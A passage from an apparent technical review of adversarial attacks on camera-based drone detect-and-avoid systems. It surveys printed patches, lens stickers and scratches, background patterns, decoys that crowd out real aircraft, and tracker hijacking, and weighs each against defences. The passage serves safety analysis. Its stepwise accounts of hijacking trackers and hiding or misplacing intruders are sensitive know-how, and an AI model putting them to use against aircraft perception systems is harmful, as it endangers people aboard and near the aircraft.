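Hiding an object in some frames may not change what a vehicle does. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested this in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), using published attacks on stop signs. They printed the altered signs, filmed them on a real road from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance. They then reproduced those miss rates in a driving simulator with a tracker, a route planner and brakes.

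On average, the attacks hid the sign in about 45% of frames. The simulated car still stopped in all ten runs of each attack at 25, 30 and 35 mph, because the attacks worked badly at the distances where it had to decide whether to brake. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 m to brake, and between 15 and 20 m one of the detectors still found the altered sign in 90% of frames. The tracker had therefore confirmed the sign before the car reached its braking point.

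A tracker helps the defender because it can confirm an intruder from one short run of detections. One setting that Wang and colleagues took from a commercial driving system confirms an object after four detections in a row. If a pattern hid an intruder in 70% of frames, independently from one frame to the next, a tracker with this setting would still have about a 40% chance of confirming the intruder within 100 frames, or ten seconds at AirTrack's frame rate. Real misses tend to cluster, which would help the attacker.

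Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to match the way a car approaches a sign. Earlier methods had trained the pattern equally on all apparent sizes. At constant speed, the number of frames in which an object appears s pixels wide is proportional to 1/s², so the camera records far more small views than large ones. The team chose training sizes in that proportion and left out distances too short for braking to matter. This raised the share of runs in which the car failed to stop from zero to about 70%. The same changes to a patterned T-shirt raised the rate of simulated collisions with a pedestrian from 47 to 82%. Poor attack design therefore partly explains why cars so seldom failed to stop for the original signs.

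Attacks have been less successful in tests on real cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four car models from leading brands. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute model and car, 28 had no effect, although one attack worked every time against one function. The overall success rate was 6.7%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers. One reason was that once the cars had detected a sign, they stored its position until they had passed it. An attack that hid a sign therefore had to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while a fake sign had to succeed only once.

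DAA software cannot store an intruder's position in this way because the intruder moves, but a tracker can predict its position through short gaps in detection. A useful measure of an attack is therefore the longest unbroken time for which the detector misses the target. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) uses this measure in a test where a car starts 20 m away and approaches a pedestrian with a patterned sheet of A4 paper on their chest.

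The redesigned stop signs also show why this kind of attack is harder in the air. The distances that matter for a car are roughly 15 to 35 m, and the smallest signs used in training were 30 pixels wide. A drone must track an intruder before it comes within about 700 m, where a 1 m panel is 4 pixels wide. A pattern that began to work at 200 m would be too late to prevent the first detection, though it could still make the software lose a track.

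### What remains of a pattern at 700 m

When a pattern is too small for the camera to resolve, the camera records only its average. If half of a panel is black paint that reflects 5% of the light and half is white paint that reflects 85%, a distant camera records the same brightness as it would for plain grey paint reflecting 45%, however the black and white areas are arranged.

The attacker can then change only the aircraft's overall contrast with the background and, to some extent, its visible outline. Camouflage designers worked on the same problem long before neural networks. Gordon, in *Concealment Design by Engineering Methods*, a report from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, explains that how far away people can see a target depends on how strongly its surfaces contrast with the background.

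Reducing that contrast could matter for a drone even without an optimised pattern. If AirTrack's range followed the square-root rule that applies roughly to human vision, halving an aircraft's contrast would shorten the reliable range from 700 m to about 500 m. That is less than the ASTM specification requires for any of its five configurations.

No paint colour can match every background. An aircraft seen against the sky often shows its shaded side, and even a white aircraft usually looks dark because paint only reflects the light that reaches it. The sky also varies with the sun's position and the cloud, so a colour that blends in during one encounter may stand out in the next.

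If part of the aircraft blends into the sky, the detector may draw a box around only the rest. A network that has learned to judge distance from size could then place the intruder too far away. AirTrack's estimate of the time to closest approach is less affected because it uses the ratio of two box areas, so the error cancels if the box is too small by the same factor in both frames. But if more of the aircraft becomes visible as it approaches, the box grows too quickly and the calculated time is too short, which would make the drone turn early.

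### The Yehudi lights

From 1943, the US Navy's Project Yehudi hid aircraft with lamps instead of paint. Search aircraft needed to get within 30 seconds' flying time of a surfaced German submarine before its crew saw them and dived. The project fitted forward-facing lamps in the nose and along the front edges of the wings. One light sensor pointed at the sky and another at a reference lamp, and a circuit adjusted the lamps until the two readings matched.

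In a 1945 trial, a ship's crew first saw an Avenger torpedo bomber with the lamps at 3,000 yards (2.7 km), whereas they could see an ordinary aircraft at about 12 miles (19 km) under the same conditions. The lamps shortened the sighting distance by a factor of seven without changing the aircraft's size or shape. If they shortened AirTrack's reliable tracking range of 700 m by the same factor, the drone would first track the intruder reliably at 100 m, about a second before a collision at 180 knots. Nobody appears to have tested the lamps against a neural network.

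The lamps worked because observers could not see them individually. The designers estimated that lamps up to 1.2 m apart would merge at 3.2 km. At that distance, lamps 1.2 m apart would be almost exactly one pixel apart on the example camera. At 1,000 m, they would be more than 3 pixels apart, and the camera could begin to separate them.

The lights also worked in only one direction. To save power, each lamp had a beam 3 degrees wide and 6 degrees high, so the pilot had to keep the nose pointed at the submarine. In a crosswind, this meant flying a curved path. Anyone outside the beam would have seen a dark aircraft. The lights never entered service, and better radar after the war made them obsolete, but a drone that relies on cameras alone doesn't have the protection of radar.

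### When an intruder fills more pixels

A pattern may be large enough in the image to work if the camera has a narrow view. A camera with the same 2,448 pixels spread over 10 degrees has a focal length of about 14,000 pixels, so a 1 m panel at 1,000 m would be 14 pixels wide instead of 3. A 3 m panel would be 42 pixels wide, about the size at which patches worked on vehicles. Because a narrow view covers less of the sky, a drone would need many such cameras or one that turns towards each suspected aircraft.

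Large aircraft also have more surface for a pattern. Seen from the side at 700 m, an airliner's fuselage 38 m long and 4 m high would cover about 150 by 16 pixels on the example camera. But airliners carry transponders, so a drone that can receive their signals does not depend on its camera to find them.

Small drones usually get close enough for patterns to matter only very late in an encounter. By the ViSafe rule, a drone fills only 14 pixels when it becomes reliably trackable, and any pattern on it fills fewer. At 10 m, the example camera would record a 0.35 m drone at 96 pixels. Two drones closing at 20 m/s would then be half a second from collision, but drones flying in formation or inspecting the same bridge might stay that close for minutes. Most evidence on patches comes from such short ranges. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*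 (2026), for example, a printed patch was most effective when the person wearing it stood 1 to 1.5 m from the camera.

*Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Powered Object Detection in Low-Altitude Defense* (2026) studies patches on aircraft. It reports an average success rate of 79% against YOLOv8 detectors, and more than 65% when a patch made for one version of YOLOv8 was used against another. The images come from MAR20, a set of overhead images of military aircraft on the ground, so the tests include neither the background a drone would encounter nor the approach of another aircraft.

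Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, included aircraft in flight but used only five photographs. They computed a separate patch for each photograph and pasted it in digitally. The patches lowered a Faster R-CNN detector's AP from almost 100 to 6.7, while a plain white patch lowered it to 68.6 and a black one to 69.5. Each patch had to work on only one photograph, so the patches are closer to the 24 individually fitted decals of Shrestha and colleagues than to a paint scheme. Wise and Plested also set each patch's position and size from the detector's box, so a patch could extend beyond the aircraft into the sky.

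A pattern large enough to hide an intruding aircraft from a detector may itself reveal the aircraft. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, computed 24 patches to hide vehicles from a detector in drone images, then trained a second detector to find the patches. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were easier to find. On average, the second detector found the patches 24% more reliably than the first had found unpatched vehicles. It mostly missed two black-and-white patches, probably because it had been trained on coloured ones. A drone would only need to detect that something in the sky carried such a pattern, without identifying the pattern.

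### Who would hide an intruder

Pilots of light aircraft and helicopters have little reason to hide from a drone's camera, because doing so removes one safeguard against a collision that would also damage their own aircraft. An attacker with an expendable drone does not face that risk and might want to hit a delivery drone, but a small drone is already hard to detect in time, so a pattern would add little. An attacker who only wants the delivery drone to swerve can fly something visible into its path, without any pattern.

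Putting a pattern on someone else's aircraft requires access to it on the ground. The pattern would have to be large to have any effect at long range, and the pilot would probably notice it when walking round the aircraft before take-off. A person with that much access could endanger the aircraft more directly.

Some aircraft may be hard to detect even though nobody intended to hide them from drones. Air forces paint many aircraft in sky colours to lower their contrast, and some of these fly low enough to meet drones. Grey civil aircraft may also be hard to detect under an overcast sky. An operator could measure this effect by flying the same encounters with white, dark and grey aircraft and comparing the distances at which the system starts to track them.

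## Patterns in the sky, on the ground and on the lens

An attacker who cannot alter the intruder or the drone's computer could still change the scene around the intruder or mark the drone's lens. In the toy model of a tiny target, most of the attacker's influence came from changes to the background. In practice, that influence depends on how much a real detector responds to pixels far from the target, and on whether a pattern can stay beside a moving aircraft in the image.

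### How distant pixels affect a detection

A convolutional network computes each value in a layer from a small block of values in the layer below, usually 3 by 3. After two such layers, each value depends on 5 by 5 pixels, which are its receptive field. The receptive field grows faster once the network has shrunk its internal maps. On a map with one cell for every 8 pixels in each direction, like AirTrack's output grid, each further 3-by-3 layer widens the receptive field by 16 pixels, so ten layers add 160. A light aircraft 1,000 m away is 30 pixels wide, so most of the pixels that can influence its score show something else.

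Training encourages a network to use those pixels because context helps. A dark speck in open sky is more likely to be an aircraft than the same speck among rooftops. A transformer's receptive field is the whole frame.

### Changes that leave the target untouched

Li, Bian and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, altered only patches of background. They placed three patches near each group of objects, at least a fifth of the largest object's length away, where the gradient was strongest. They then gradually enlarged the patches and adjusted their pixels to simultaneously lower the scores of correct detections, shift the detections' boxes and raise the scores of empty background. The typical change inside a patch was at most about 4.5 steps out of 255 for two-stage detectors and 8 for single-stage ones.

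The attack was white-box and digital, on 2,000 photographs from COCO. These are the mean AP scores of four of the 13 detectors, with the type of network that extracts the image features:

| Detector | No change | Random noise in the patches | Optimised patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-152 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 36.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 41.9 |
| SSD, VGG16 | 48.3 | 47.8 | 24.5 |
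| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 49.0 | 49.6 | 33.3 |

Detection performance fell most in percentage terms for small objects. The ResNet-152 detector's AP fell from 20.0 to 4.6 (77%) for the smallest of four size groups and from 72.0 to 43.2 (40%) for the largest. Li and colleagues suggest that a small object's receptive field includes more of its surroundings, as the toy model assumes. But the absolute loss was greater for the large objects, so this evidence has the same weakness as the comparison of object sizes by Nguyen and colleagues.

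The effect weakened as the patches moved away from the object, even within the theoretical receptive field. It also depended heavily on knowing the model. Patches computed on the ResNet-152 detector lowered the score of a similar detector with a ResNet-101 network only from 66.0 to 59.5, and barely affected SSD.

Distance is less of an obstacle when attacking transformers. In *Butterfly Effect Attack*, Doan, Yüksel and Cheng (2022) changed only the right half of road photographs and looked for errors in the left half. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates candidate patterns, and favoured patterns that were faint, far from any object and damaging to detection. The method needs no access to the model's parameters, but with about 100 candidates and 100 rounds it runs the detector roughly 10,000 times per image.

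Doan and colleagues trained 25 copies of YOLOv5 and 25 of DETR from different random starting points and tested each on 16 images. DETR's performance fell more than YOLOv5's for a given pattern strength. In one image, a barely visible change on the right shrank DETR's box around a car on the left, while a plainly visible change left YOLOv5's result almost unchanged. Other changes made objects vanish or created a pedestrian who wasn't there. The results appear mostly as graphs and examples, so they don't show how often each error occurred. They are also hard to reconcile with tests by Nguyen and colleagues, in which DETR was the least affected of seven detectors under a different white-box attack. A wide receptive field gives an attacker more places to put a pattern, but it doesn't determine how vulnerable a detector is overall.

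### A printed surround for parked aircraft

These faint changes would not survive printing, but a stronger pattern can. In *CBA* (contextual background attack), Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed a printed background for aircraft seen from above. The pattern fills a square around the aircraft up to its outline, leaving the aircraft unpainted.

Researchers photographed 18 model aircraft at a scale of 1:400 and ran 20 detectors on the pictures. Without a pattern in the background, the detectors' average confidence ranged from 0.71 to almost 1. When the background had a pattern computed for the detector being tested, ten detectors found none of the 18 aircraft, and the highest average confidence among the others was 0.438. A pattern computed on the smallest version of YOLOv5 also hid all 18 aircraft from seven other detectors.

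The pattern's position mattered a great deal. An older method that puts a patch beside the aircraft left average confidence between 0.60 and 0.97 on the detectors that Lian and colleagues list in detail, even though the attacker knew the model. Lian and colleagues also gave the older patches the same size and position as their own, but they barely changed the results, so covering the ground around the aircraft was not enough without the right pattern.

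*A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023), a later benchmark from the same group, ranked detectors by how well they withstood this attack and ordinary corruptions of overhead images. YOLOv5 came first or second under each of the seven corruptions, which included fog, rain and several kinds of noise. Neither YOLOv5 nor YOLOv3 was in the top five against the printed background. The YOLO family also did best in the AOT-C benchmark, but this ranking suggests that result is not evidence of resistance to an attack.

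This attack is well suited to parked aircraft. The pattern has to touch the aircraft's outline on all sides, so a 40 m airliner would need a printed surface more than 40 m across. The airliner would also have to stay still, because it would leave the pattern behind when it moved.

### Objects beside an intruder in the sky

An attacker could hang a pattern from a balloon or kite, but it would look smaller with distance, just as the intruder does. It would have to be about 7 m wide to span 20 pixels of the example camera's image from 1,000 m away. At 300 m, 2.2 m would be enough, but a nearer pattern is harder to keep beside the intruder in the image.

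Suppose a drone flying at 60 knots (31 m/s) is on a collision course with an aircraft 30 degrees to one side of its path, and a tethered balloon hangs in the same direction, 300 m away. The aircraft stays at one point in the image. The balloon drifts sideways at

31 × sin(30°) / 300 = 0.05 radians per second,

or about 140 pixels per second. It would cross a receptive field 64 pixels wide in less than half a second. A balloon directly on the drone's path would stay in place, but the drone would then have to avoid the balloon too.

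### Patterns on the ground

A pattern on the ground can be much larger than anything in the air, but it can appear behind an intruder only when the drone sees the intruder against the terrain. Suppose the drone is 120 m up and a helicopter 500 m away is climbing through 60 m. The line of sight through the helicopter meets flat ground 1,000 m from the drone. A 20 m square sheet there would be 55 pixels wide in the example camera's image but only about 7 pixels high, because the camera sees it at a shallow angle. The narrowest pair of light and dark stripes the camera could record would measure 73 cm across the line of sight but 6 m along it, so the sheet would hold about three pairs along the line of sight.

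The sheet would also move relative to the helicopter. On a collision course, the direction to the helicopter is constant, so the point on the ground behind it moves forward at the drone's own speed. The 20 m sheet would therefore be directly behind the helicopter for about two thirds of a second. But the shallow angle slows the sheet's apparent movement, so it would stay within 32 pixels of the helicopter for about six seconds, which is long enough to matter if the detector's receptive field is that wide.

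No published experiment appears to have tested a ground pattern against an air-to-air detector. Rooftops and field boundaries already produce strong contrasts, and a detector trained on such backgrounds may ignore the pattern too. The attacker would also have to know where the two flight paths would converge. Delivery drones may repeat their routes, but other aircraft seldom follow a route that precisely. AirTrack already misses 64% of aircraft below the horizon, so a pattern would add to an existing weakness.

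Roads are easier for the attacker in all these respects. Signs, lane surfaces and parked vehicles stay where they are, and cars pass them at a distance of a few metres, in a known lane and at a predictable speed. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier attacks that use the road. One disguises a pattern as a road marking to disturb distance estimates, and the other uses posters on the road surface to fool 3D object detectors.

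### Drones that carry patterns

A pattern on a second drone could follow the target instead of staying in one place. *Flying Adversarial Patches* had tested this idea only on recorded images. Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) tried it in flight in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*.

The victim was a very small drone that follows a person. Its network, PULP-Frontnet, takes a 160-by-96-pixel grey image and outputs the person's position and the direction they face, and the drone steers to keep them in the centre of the view. The attacking drone carried two printed patterns, one on each side, and turned to show one or the other. The software optimised the patterns together with their places in the image, so that each combination should make the network output a position chosen by the attacker and so steer the victim where the attacker wants.

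The attacker tried to make the victim fly along a curve that was 1 m wide from side to side. These are the victim's average distances from that curve:

| In the flight space | Average distance from the attacker's curve |
|---|---|
| Person only, no attack | 0.57 m |
| Attacking drone only | 0.47 m |
| Person and attacking drone | 0.34 m |

The differences are modest, given that the distance varied by more than 0.2 m within each test. Hanfeld and colleagues attribute the lowest figure partly to the person's path, because the person distracted the victim in the second half of that test. The patterns caused so much drag that the attacking drone could not move fast, which kept all the errors high. The experiment shows that a flying pattern can disturb such a network, but not that an attacker can use one to steer a drone accurately.

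The task also differs from DAA because PULP-Frontnet always outputs a person's position, even when no person is in view, whereas an intruder detector can report no detection. On the example camera, a half-metre panel would be about 28 pixels wide from 50 m away. An attacking drone at that distance and the same height would be well inside the 500 ft that defines an NMAC, so a working DAA system would have to avoid it, whatever pattern it carried. Holding position ahead of a 60-knot delivery drone while carrying a panel would also be much harder than flying slowly indoors.

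### Marks on the lens

A mark on the camera avoids all these problems of distance and movement because it stays in the same part of every frame, at the same size, however far away the intruder is. But the camera cannot focus on the mark, which is a drawback for the attacker.

When a camera focuses on distant objects, light from a speck on the lens cover spreads over a disc in the image. If the opening that admits light is a wide, the speck is s in front of the lens, and f is the focal length in pixels, the disc is about

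f × a / s

pixels wide. For the example camera, with an opening of 3 mm and a speck 10 mm in front of the lens, that is 825 pixels, or a third of the frame. The size of the speck hardly affects the size of the disc, but it does affect how dark the disc is. A speck 0.5 mm wide blocks about 3% of the light.

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, met this limit when they printed patterns of small dots on transparent film and put the film over a lens. Below a certain size, smaller dots did not produce smaller spots in the image, only fainter ones. They therefore photographed 50 printed dots to find out what a dot does to an image, and allowed their software to choose only the positions and colours. Each pixel under a spot becomes

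(1 − α) × original + α × dot colour,

where α is the spot's opacity.

The film was meant to make an image classifier, which names the main object in a picture, give a particular wrong answer. With six dots on the lens, the classifier labelled a street sign correctly in 19% of 1,000 video frames and called it a guitar pick in 61%. It labelled a keyboard correctly in 27% and called it a computer mouse in 55%. Across five such tests, it gave the intended wrong answer 52% of the time on average. The published baseline accuracy, 64% for street signs and 85% for keyboards, was measured on ImageNet photographs rather than these video frames.

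*The Translucent Patch* (Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to object detectors, using a film with a few blurred ovals optimised to hide stop signs from YOLOv5 while leaving other objects detectable. The film lowered the average precision for stop signs by about 42%, both in digital tests and on a camera with the printed film attached. Detection of the other classes stayed at nearly 80%. The attacker needs direct access to the lens, for example through the supply chain.

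Some of these attacks rely largely on colour, which a greyscale system like AirTrack does not use. Zolfi and colleagues put a plain cyan film on the front camera of a Tesla Model X, and the car displayed a red traffic light as green. A plain red film hid a stop sign. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes a colour film placed between the lens and the object, and *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) lists raindrop-like patterns on translucent stickers.

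None of these experiments used small targets. The formula for a spot suggests that a distant aircraft would lose contrast with the sky around it. Both lie under the same part of the disc, so the spot multiplies the difference between them by 1 − α. With an opacity of 0.3, a difference of 20 steps becomes 14. By the rough square-root rule for human vision, AirTrack's reliable range would then drop from 700 m to about 590 m, too short for any of the five ASTM configurations.

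A spot on the lens is more dangerous on a collision course because the intruder's bearing stays constant. If the drone holds its heading, a spot that covers the intruder at 1,000 m would still cover it at 300 m. Dirt, a water drop or a fingerprint would have the same effect. The attacker cannot know the intruder's direction in advance, but a spot a third of the frame wide covers many possible directions.

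Spots like these are easy to find. Averaging a few hundred frames from a moving drone blurs the scenery away and leaves whatever is fixed to the lens. Crews can also clean and inspect the lens between flights. A second camera with an overlapping view would help too.

### Scratches and aimed lights

Checks of this kind could miss a mark that shows only under bright light. He et al. studied small scratches on a lens or its protective cover. In ordinary light the image looks normal, but a bright, compact light shining through the scratch creates a streak near the light in the image.

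He and colleagues used scratches on a camera's cover to attack software that estimates the distance to a car from a single image. They described each scratch by its angle and its offset from the centre of the cover, then searched for the two scratches that most changed the estimates over a sequence of frames. The search needed only the model's outputs. Light from the car's headlights, or daylight reflected from its body, produced streaks at the scratches. On recorded driving scenes, the streaks made cars appear up to 32% closer or 36% farther away. The researchers also engraved the pattern on acrylic and glass covers and filmed a real car with a scratched and a clean cover side by side. The errors were well above the normal variation between frames.

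Aircraft have landing lights and shiny surfaces, so an intruder could also trigger such a streak. AirTrack also estimates distance from appearance, and a 36% error would be more than twice the ASTM limit. However, the cars were large in the image, and nobody appears to have tested whether a streak has the same effect on a target only a few pixels across. The attacker also needs unattended access to the camera and must choose the scratches for one part of the image.

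An attacker without access to the camera could aim a light at it. Earlier attacks described by He and colleagues used lasers, projectors and bright lamps. One shines two lights at a pair of cameras to create a false depth, and another places lens flare over a traffic sign. All of these need a person or device to act during the encounter. A beam that spreads by one thousandth of its distance is 0.5 m wide at 500 m, and a drone crossing it at 60 knots would leave it in 16 milliseconds, so the attacker would have to track the drone continuously. Sun glare is a more common problem for a DAA camera than a hostile lamp because the sun doesn't have to be aimed.

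### Birds, balloons and cloud edges

Many things in the sky look like aircraft when they are only a few pixels wide. A bird with a 1 m wingspan 90 m away is as wide in the image as a light aircraft at 1,000 m. A 30 cm balloon at 275 m is about as wide as that aircraft's cabin. Small gaps and dark edges in broken cloud can also appear as isolated specks.

AirTrack's classifier is meant to remove these. It learned from the detectors' mistakes, so it should work best on decoys similar to those in its training images. An unusual object, such as a sky lantern, may be more likely to get past it.

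Software could also flag a false aircraft by comparing its estimated distance with how quickly its box grows. Suppose a 1.1 m kite hangs 100 m ahead of a drone flying at 60 knots. It looks as wide as a light aircraft at 1,000 m, and a network that judges distance by size could place it there. But the kite's box grows quickly, and the growth formula gives 3.2 seconds to closest approach. An aircraft that covered 1,000 m in that time would be closing at about 600 knots, which is possible with a military jet but not with a light aircraft.

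The drone would still have to avoid the kite, so "false aircraft" is a loose term for anything solid. The truly false cases are cloud edges, reflections and computed patterns, where there is nothing to hit.

### Crowding out the real aircraft

Decoys could also cause a missed detection without fooling the classifier. AirTrack's second detector examines only four windows, so if four decoys score higher than the intruder, no window is centred on the aircraft. The classifier could then correctly reject all four decoys, but the aircraft would never have reached it. This is an inference from the published design, and nobody appears to have tested it.

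The intruder might still fall inside a decoy's window, which extends 256 pixels from its peak in each direction. This would happen if the decoys were a tight flock of birds around the intruder, but decoys spread across the sky would leave most positions uncovered. The decoys would also have to keep outranking the intruder, whose score should rise as it approaches.

Li and colleagues' background patches offer some evidence that crowding works. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN also pass only their highest-ranked candidates to a second stage, though usually hundreds of them. Patches designed only to raise the scores of empty background reduced AP by 18 to 22% in all five two-stage detectors. Some of that loss probably came from false detections that survived the second stage, so the share due to crowding is unknown. AirTrack should be easier to crowd because it has only four places for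 candidates.

Other published attacks use extra candidate boxes to slow a detector down. Many detectors output several overlapping boxes for each object and then compare the boxes in pairs to remove duplicates. With 100 boxes there are at most 4,950 pairs, but with 10,000 there are about 50 million. The Phantom Sponges attack adds large numbers of weak boxes while leaving the real detections in place, so the output looks normal but arrives late.

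AirTrack's limit of four windows should protect it from most of this delay, because extra peaks do not add to the second detector's computation. The limit also makes crowding possible. Designers could reduce that risk by reserving a window for each aircraft the system is already tracking, though this would not help with an intruder it has yet to detect. Raising the limit to eight would help in both cases but would double the second detector's computation. To judge whether the extra computation is worthwhile, researchers could run AirTrack on the AOT images and count how often a real aircraft ranks fifth or lower.

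## When missed detections lead to a failed avoidance

A detector that misses an intruder in one frame often finds it again a tenth of a second later, so one missed frame rarely matters. Avoidance can fail when the detector misses the intruder for long enough that the drone loses track of it or starts tracking it too late to turn away. AirTrack detects only 46% of aircraft across all images, but Ghosh and colleagues report that in 96% of encounters it tracked the intruder for at least 3 seconds before the range fell below 2,000 ft (610 m).

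### How a track starts and ends

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes two rules that most trackers follow. The tracker creates a track only after the detector has found an object in several consecutive frames, which filters out one-off false detections. It deletes the track after a set number of frames without a matching detection. Jia and colleagues treat 0.2 seconds to create a track and 2 seconds to delete it as standard, which is 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second. At AirTrack's ten frames a second, the same times would be 2 and 20 frames. Real systems often use shorter times.

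During a gap in detection, the tracker predicts the object's position from its last known motion. This should work fairly well for an intruder on a collision course, because it barely moves in the image. The estimates still become outdated quickly, since two aircraft closing at 180 knots get 185 m closer in 2 seconds.

Suppose a pattern hides an intruder in 90% of frames, independently from one frame to the next, and the tracker drops a track after n straight misses. The chance that any given run of n frames contains only misses is 0.9ⁿ. With p as the chance of a miss, the average number of frames until the first such run ends is

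(1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p) × pⁿ).

| Misses that end a track | Chance that a given run of that length is all misses | Average time until the tracker drops the track, at 10 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.7 s |
| 10 | 35% | 1.9 s |
| 20 | 12% | 7.2 s |
| 60 | 0.2% | 9 minutes |

A tracker that tolerates long gaps between detections therefore resists this attack well once it has a track, but starting a track is much harder. If the tracker requires four detections in a row and the detector finds the intruder in 10% of frames, the average wait is about 18 minutes. Requiring only two in a row cuts the wait to 11 seconds, but an intruder closing head-on at 180 knots covers 1,000 m in less time than that. A tracker that accepted any three detections in 20 frames would confirm the intruder in about a third of all 2-second windows, but it would also confirm more false tracks.

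### Why a fixed pattern does better than chance

These figures assume that misses are independent from frame to frame, which is roughly true when sensor noise causes them. A pattern on the intruder or the lens stays the same, and at 1,000 m the intruder's image widens by only 0.3 pixels per frame. The network therefore receives almost the same input each time and tends to make the same mistake.

Long runs of missed detections are more likely when misses cluster in time. Suppose a pattern hides the intruder in 90% of frames. If misses are independent, the chance of missing it in ten given consecutive frames is 35%. If the chance of another miss after a miss is 98%, the chance of ten straight misses rises to 0.9 × 0.98⁹, or 75%. The relative difference is much larger for a weaker pattern. If the pattern hides the intruder in half of all frames, the chance of ten straight misses is 0.1% with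 independent misses and 42% with the same clustering.

Detections also cluster, which makes the tracker more likely to confirm the intruder at some point. In the 90% case, the same model makes a run of four detections about 550 times as likely as it would be if detections were independent. The outcome then depends on when the misses occur. A pattern that fails to hide the intruder only at long range, where the drone would first detect it, is much less useful to an attacker than one with the same miss rate that fails only in the last second.

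### Misleading the tracker

An attacker who can also create false boxes does not need a long run of misses. Jia and colleagues showed this with digital patches on the backs of cars in recorded driving video. Their attack, called tracker hijacking, works in four steps:

1. The patch erases the car's true box and creates a similar box slightly to one side, close enough for the tracker to match it to the existing track.
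2. The tracker's Kalman filter interprets the shift as motion and gives the track a false sideways speed.
3. The attack stops and the detector finds the car again, but the track has moved too far away to match it.
4. The tracker keeps the misdirected track until its deletion time runs out, and ignores the real car until it has collected enough detections to start a new track.

The team chose 20 suitable clips by hand from a random sample of 100 and used YOLOv3 as the detector. Hijacking took two to three frames on average and succeeded almost every time when the attack fooled the detector in three consecutive frames. A single frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on how much weight the filter gave new detections. An attack that only erased the box succeeded at most about 25% of the time unless it lasted for the whole deletion period.

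Jia and colleagues calculate that with a deletion time of 60 frames, a plain hiding attack needs a success rate above 98%. Even at 98%, the attack would succeed in all 60 frames only about 30% of the time if each frame were independent.

For detect-and-avoid, a brief hijack would do less damage than the road results suggest. With the standard settings, the tracker ignores the real object for only 0.2 seconds after the attack ends, and an intruder at 180 knots covers 19 m in that time. The false speed could be more dangerous. On the example aircraft camera, a box that drifts 4 pixels per frame at ten frames a second appears to move at about 0.8 degrees per second. An aircraft 1,000 m away, closing at 180 knots and on course to miss by 500 ft, would appear to move at about the same rate. An attacker who kept up the drift could make a collision course look like a near miss. Nobody appears to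 have tried this on an air-to-air tracker. The patch would need far more pixels than a distant intruder occupies, so the most likely route is through the image data.

AirTrack also has its own weakness, because it links detections by the predicted movement of the aircraft's centre. A change to the image that disturbed this prediction could break the link and erase the intruder's motion history without hiding the aircraft or moving its bounding box.

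### Attacks on newer trackers

Later work has mostly targeted trackers that follow people. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) claims to be the first attack on pedestrian trackers of this kind. It makes the tracker confuse the identities of two people, which has no direct counterpart when only one intruder is in view. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) describes two other successors. One erases the true box and surrounds it with several false boxes of similar size, so the object gets a new identity. The other, AttrackZone, is a physical attack on trackers that follow one chosen object. It takes control of the object's box through the heatmap the tracker uses to find the object.

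Except for AttrackZone, these attacks target trackers that use a detector and a separate matching step. Some recent trackers combine the two in one network and have no Kalman filter. The network carries a learned summary of each object, called a track query, from frame to frame. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attacks these queries. One version fills the tracker's fixed number of places with false objects, leaving too few for real ones. Another corrupts the stored summaries, so the tracker no longer recognises an object it was following.

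On standard videos of pedestrians, the attacks lowered HOTA, a score from 0 to 100 for detection and identification together, by up to about 30 points. Identity switches rose more than tenfold. The physical versions of the attacks, in which sound or electromagnetic interference disturbs the camera, were only simulated.

Memory smooths out an isolated bad frame, but a corrupted summary feeds into the next summary and can persist. AirTrack's detectors use only two frames, so an error in the network's input disappears after a frame or two. Future DAA systems with longer memories would probably detect faint aircraft farther away, as the tests on small targets in bad weather suggested, but they would also give an error introduced by an attacker more time to spread.

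### When the box has the wrong size

An unbroken track can still mislead the drone about how much time it has. In the earlier example, AirTrack's box widens from 10 to 11 pixels in one second, which gives a calculated time of 10 seconds. If the second width were measured one pixel larger, the calculated time would fall to 5 seconds, and if it were measured one pixel smaller, the box would not have grown and the calculation would show no approach.

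Measuring over a longer interval reduces the effect of a pixel error, but it uses up time the drone has to avoid the other aircraft. Four seconds after the same aircraft was 10 pixels wide, its true width is 15.7 pixels and 7 of the original 11 seconds remain. If that width is measured one pixel too large or too small, the estimated time remaining is 6.0 or 8.5 seconds.

Making the box too narrow by the same factor in every frame does not change the calculated time. But if a pattern makes every box 2 pixels too wide, the widths of 10 and 11 become 12 and 13, and the calculated time rises from 10 to 12 seconds. The worst case is a pattern that shrinks the box by a growing factor as the intruder approaches. To hide all of the growth between 1,000 m and 500 m, the pattern would have to cut the box to half its true width at 500 m.

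A system can avoid these errors by not estimating distance. *Vision-based Non-Cooperative Intruder Detect and Avoid using Deep Learning Techniques* (Dadkhah Tehrani, Weintraub and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to choose an avoidance manoeuvre from the intruder's position in the image, without an estimate of depth. It was tested only in simulation. This approach removes the distance estimate that an attack could corrupt, but it still depends on detection. Position in the image also does not show how close the intruder is, because an intruder on a collision course keeps the same position whether it is 2 km or 200 m away.

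### An umbrella that draws drones closer

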